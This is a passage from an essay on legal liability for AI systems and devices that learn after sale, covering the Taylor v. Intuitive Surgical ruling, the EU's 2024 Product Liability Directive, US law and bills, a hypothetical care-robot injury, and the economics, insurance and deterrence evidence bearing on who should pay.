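The company advised surgeons to begin with simple cases. It told them to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt the patient steeply head-down. Taylor had an index of 39 and three earlier operations of that kind. Bildsten didn't tilt him steeply because of his weight. During the operation, Taylor's rectum was torn. He needed a ventilator, lost control of his bladder and could no longer walk without help. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified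 that the complications had hastened his death.

The surgeon and the hospital settled, leaving the claim that the company's warnings were inadequate. A jury found that the company had not been negligent in warning the surgeon, Bildsten. But in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court set that verdict aside and ordered a new trial, because the jury should also have considered whether the company had warned the hospital.

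Drug and device makers can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who passes on what each patient needs to know. The company argued that warning the surgeon, Bildsten, also met its duty to the hospital. The court replied that surgeons don't act as messengers between manufacturers and hospitals, and that a hospital has its own duty to decide which surgeons may use a machine. It compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft's manual as much as its pilots do. The court also held that strict liability applied, so the new jury would have to decide whether the warnings were adequate, and the company couldn't defend inadequate warnings by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

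Taylor's hospital let surgeons use the robot alone after two proctored operations. Two other hospitals in the state required three and four. Experts testified that surgeons don't become confident with the robot until they have done 150 to 250 operations with it. A hospital that knew this might have asked for more supervision, or insisted that a surgeon's first solo patients meet the company's own criteria.

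The state hospital association sided with the company, arguing that hospitals aren't best placed to choose a patient's operation. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, called the ruling an unwarranted expansion of the law. But the hospital would only have to decide when Bildsten could do Taylor's type of operation without a proctor, not choose the operation for Taylor.

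The da Vinci robot didn't learn. If it had, its original manual would soon have been out of date, and the hospital would have needed new warnings as the robot's behaviour changed. A hospital that received warnings every day would stop reading them, so a maker could instead send one whenever the robot's decisions differed by a set amount from those of the version the hospital approved.

### Europe's new rules for products that change

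The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and expressly treats software as a product. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. The directive requires courts to consider, among other factors, the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Its preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. The directive doesn't specify how safe a learning product must be in its first month. A court that reasoned as in *Nettleship* would expect it to be as safe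 as a finished one.

Under the old law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the product went on sale. That would have been an easy defence for the maker of a system that keeps learning after sale. The new directive removes this defence for defects in software, including updates, while the product remains under the manufacturer's control, which includes being able to supply updates. The manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

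Manufacturers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A company can't rely on its own ignorance if others could have discovered the defect. If the product stays under the company's control after the sale, knowledge that emerges during that time counts too. A danger that researchers describe in 2028 could therefore defeat the defence for an injury in 2029, even if the company sold the product in 2027. Member states may exclude the defence in some circumstances.

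The directive also eases the problem that Martin Wilsher faced. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The company can then try to prove the opposite, which will be hard if it can't reconstruct its system as it was on the day of the injury.

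The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses. If CodeBot learned a bad habit and its bugs cost a company a month's sales, the company would have to rely on its contract or another branch of law.

### The United States

American product liability law is mostly state law, and it fits changing products less well. Many courts draw on the American Law Institute's summary of the law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), under which the test is whether a product was defective when the company sold or distributed it. Someone injured by a live learner could argue that the learning method itself was badly designed, since the method was in the product from the start. They would generally have to show that a reasonable alternative was available,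 such as tested batch updates. They could also argue that the company should have warned customers once it knew of the danger.

Courts are still deciding whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to go ahead. This early ruling didn't decide whether the company was liable, and the case didn't depend on live learning. No court appears to have decided a claim about an injury caused by live learning.

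Bills in Congress differ on whether to expand or limit developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, would protect developers from some lawsuits over tools that doctors and other professionals use, if the developers publish technical details of their models.

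The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. As Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers of frontier AI liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would suit systems that learn in use, because the harmful lessons they learn are usually unintended. The Act's coverage would depend heavily on its definitions. A visitor hurt by a customer's AI system seems to be a third party, but the customer might not be, and a law about frontier models might not cover a specialised robot.

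### A care robot that learned in another home

Suppose a company rents out 10,000 robots that help frail people get out of bed. All the robots share one model, which learns from every home. Mr A is fairly strong and dislikes being held for long, so he keeps telling his robot to let go sooner. The model learns that people prefer this. A week later, Mrs B's robot lets go before her legs can take her weight, and she breaks a hip.

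Under negligence, Mrs B must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. She could argue that it shouldn't have applied a strong man's preferences to a weaker woman without checking that they were safe for her. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Suppose that holding each lesson back for a week of testing would cost the company €200,000 a year and prevent four broken hips, each causing €80,000 of harm. The testing would cost less than the €320,000 of harm it prevented, so leaving it out looks negligent.

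If the tests would prevent only two broken hips, they would cost more than the €160,000 of harm they avoided. The company could then reasonably skip them, and Mrs B would get no compensation, though her injury would be the same. Courts rarely have such exact figures, so the outcome is hard to predict.

Under the EU directive, the cost of testing doesn't determine liability. The table applies if the company put Mrs B's robot into service after December 9, 2026.

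| Question | Negligence | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| What must Mrs B prove? | The company was careless, and this caused her fall | The robot was defective, and this caused her fall |
| Does it help the company that it tested carefully? | Yes, often decisively | Only if nobody could have discovered the defect |
| Does it help that the robot was safe when it arrived? | Somewhat | No, if the company could still update it |
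| Can she get the robot's records? | It depends on the court's rules | Yes, once her claim is plausible |

The company would probably struggle with the state-of-knowledge defence, since engineers already know that what a model learns from one group can be wrong for another. Its better argument is that the robot may not have caused the fall, since frail people also fall without robots, just as premature babies can go blind without extra oxygen. Mrs B needs records showing when the robot let go, what it had learned that week and where that learning came from.

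Strict liability still wouldn't cover every fall. If the robots had stopped improving and dropped one person in every million lifts, far fewer than human carers drop, a court might decide that they were as safe as anyone could expect. Mrs B has a stronger claim if the fault came from a recent lesson, because the same robot would have held her safely a week earlier. Mr A is unlikely to be liable under either rule, because he only told a robot how he liked to be helped.

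### Whether makers should pay for learning

Steven Shavell set out the main economic argument in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A company that is liable only for carelessness doesn't pay for harm it causes despite being careful, so it has a reason to be careful but no reason to limit how much of a risky activity it does.

The liability rule affects how quickly a company launches a system that is still learning. Suppose launching a care robot in 10,000 homes at once, instead of starting with 1,000, brings in an extra €500,000 but causes an extra €900,000 in injuries. Under a negligence rule, the company doesn't pay for those injuries if a court would regard its testing as careful enough, so it gains by launching in all 10,000 homes. Under strict liability, it pays for all the injuries and ends up €400,000 worse off than if it had started with 1,000. Strict liability therefore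 gives the company a reason to introduce the system in stages even if no regulator requires it.

The objection is that the maker pays for all the harm of learning but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose robots cause €10 million in injuries while learning. What they learn earns the maker €8 million, saves later users €3 million beyond the price they pay, and is worth €2 million to rivals who copy it. The benefits total €13 million, so the learning is worthwhile overall, but a maker that has to pay €10 million to earn €8 million won't let its robots learn in use.

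Freeing the company from liability would solve this by making injured people bear the losses while everyone else benefits. A government could instead give the company a fixed grant of just over €2 million. The size of the grant shouldn't depend on how many people the robot injures, or the company would have less reason to prevent injuries. In practice, the government wouldn't know these figures, and the company would have a reason to exaggerate the benefits to others.

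The objection is also stronger for surgery than for AI. Surgeons publish their techniques and let visitors watch, so a pioneer's rivals can learn them at little expense. An AI company can keep its model secret and charge later users for what it learned from early users.

Research on medical devices gives some support to both sides. Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that US states which limited doctors' and hospitals' liability had fewer new device patents afterwards, perhaps because demand for safer equipment fell. Their *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) found that patents for implants dropped sharply after suppliers of plastics for implants suddenly faced a much greater risk of lawsuits. A supplier that earns little from each implant has good reason to leave the market when one lawsuit could cost more than all its sales, and companies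 that provide general AI models to robot makers could react the same way. Both studies measured patents, so they don't show whether patients were better off.

### Insurance, funds and approved schemes

Insurance spreads the cost of compensating people harmed while a system learns over everyone who uses it. Keyhole gallbladder surgery caused perhaps one extra bile duct injury for every four surgeons who learned it. If each injury led to $100,000 in compensation, the cost would be $25,000 per surgeon, or $12.50 per patient over a career of 2,000 operations. That is a small amount for later patients to pay, since they benefit from the training during which the injuries happened.

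An insurer can also charge less to companies that use proctors, test their updates and keep good records. But for a new kind of system, it has no past claims on which to base the price. Insurers also rely on accidents happening independently, and one bad update could make 10,000 robots drop people in the same week. An insurer would probably cap its total payout, which would leave some victims relying on whatever money the insured company had.

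A no-fault fund pays injured people regardless of who was to blame. New Zealand has covered accidents this way since 1974, including injuries from medical treatment. In return, people generally can't sue for compensation. A patient doesn't have to show that the surgeon fell below any standard of care, so compensation doesn't depend on the question in *Wilsher* of what standard applies to junior doctors. Patients and the fund can still dispute the cause, because the fund pays only for injuries that the treatment caused.

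An AI fund might look more like the US vaccine compensation programme. A tax on each dose, 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the programme, and people injured by a covered vaccine must normally apply to it before they can sue. A similar levy on care robots would make the people who benefit from the robots' learning compensate those it harmed. A flat levy gives companies no reason to be safer than their rivals, so the levy should rise with each company's record of injuries.

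Some proposals would protect makers who follow an approved scheme. An early version of California's SB 813, in 2025, would have given developers a defence against injury claims if an approved private body had certified their model. US law already gives some medical device makers similar protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks most state-law claims about a device's design and warnings. Courts have not tested whether this protection extends to changes made under a predetermined change control plan. Most AI devices reach the market by easier routes, which generally don't give this protection.

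Such protection rewards companies for testing and gives them some certainty, but it leaves injured people without compensation when the scheme fails. Regulators can be slow, as the ASR hip showed. Under the EU directive, following the rules is not a general defence. A reasonable middle course would be to protect makers in an approved scheme from punitive damages while a fund compensates the people they injure. Regulatory pilots could use the same arrangement. Utah's waiver of some professional-conduct rules, for example, settles what a company may do but leaves open who pays for any harm.

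### Whether liability makes care safer

All these arguments assume that people who have to pay for harm will cause less of it. The evidence for this from medicine is weak. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies that compared the quality of care where doctors faced a greater or smaller risk of being sued. Of 20 studies of deaths outside childbirth, 15 found no link with the risk of a lawsuit, and the other 5 found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link.

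*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied US military hospitals, where soldiers on active duty couldn't sue over their care but their families could. Inpatient care cost about 5% less for patients who couldn't sue, and Frakes and Gruber found no sign that it was worse.

Other results suggest that liability does have some effect. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, examined five states that capped damages between 2003 and 2005. Preventable hospital injuries gradually became more common there than in other states. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2016) studied states that changed the standard doctors had to meet. Care seemed to improve where the standard was raised, but it didn't get worse where the standard was lowered or damages were capped. This study is the closest evidence on the rule in *Wilsher*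 because it concerns how much skill the law demands as well as how much a defendant pays. However, it covers all doctors, and nobody appears to have measured whether patients became safer when American courts raised the standard for residents.

Liability may do little to deter negligence because few injured patients claim. Localio and colleagues (1991) examined hospital records from New York and found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence had filed a claim. If 2 in 100 claim, an injury worth $100,000 in compensation costs the hospital and its insurer $2,000 on average, even if every claim succeeds. Insurance weakens the deterrent further, since a doctor's premium often depends more on speciality and location than on that doctor's own record.

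An AI company could respond more strongly to liability than a doctor, because it can change every copy of its system at once and because good records would make it easier for victims to discover what happened and make a claim. Fear of lawsuits might also lead a company to keep fewer records or report fewer incidents, which would weaken any registry. The EU directive discourages this by counting missing evidence against the company, but American rules on lost evidence are usually less favourable to the claimant.

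Liability can also make the people it protects less careful. A 1994 US law ended most claims against the makers of small aircraft once an aircraft was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that aircraft became less likely to crash after passing that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. There is little reason to expect the same effect from limiting liability for a robot that lifts people out of bed, because the person being lifted, unlike a pilot, can do almost nothing to prevent an accident. The company that controls what the robot learns is much better placed to prevent a fall.
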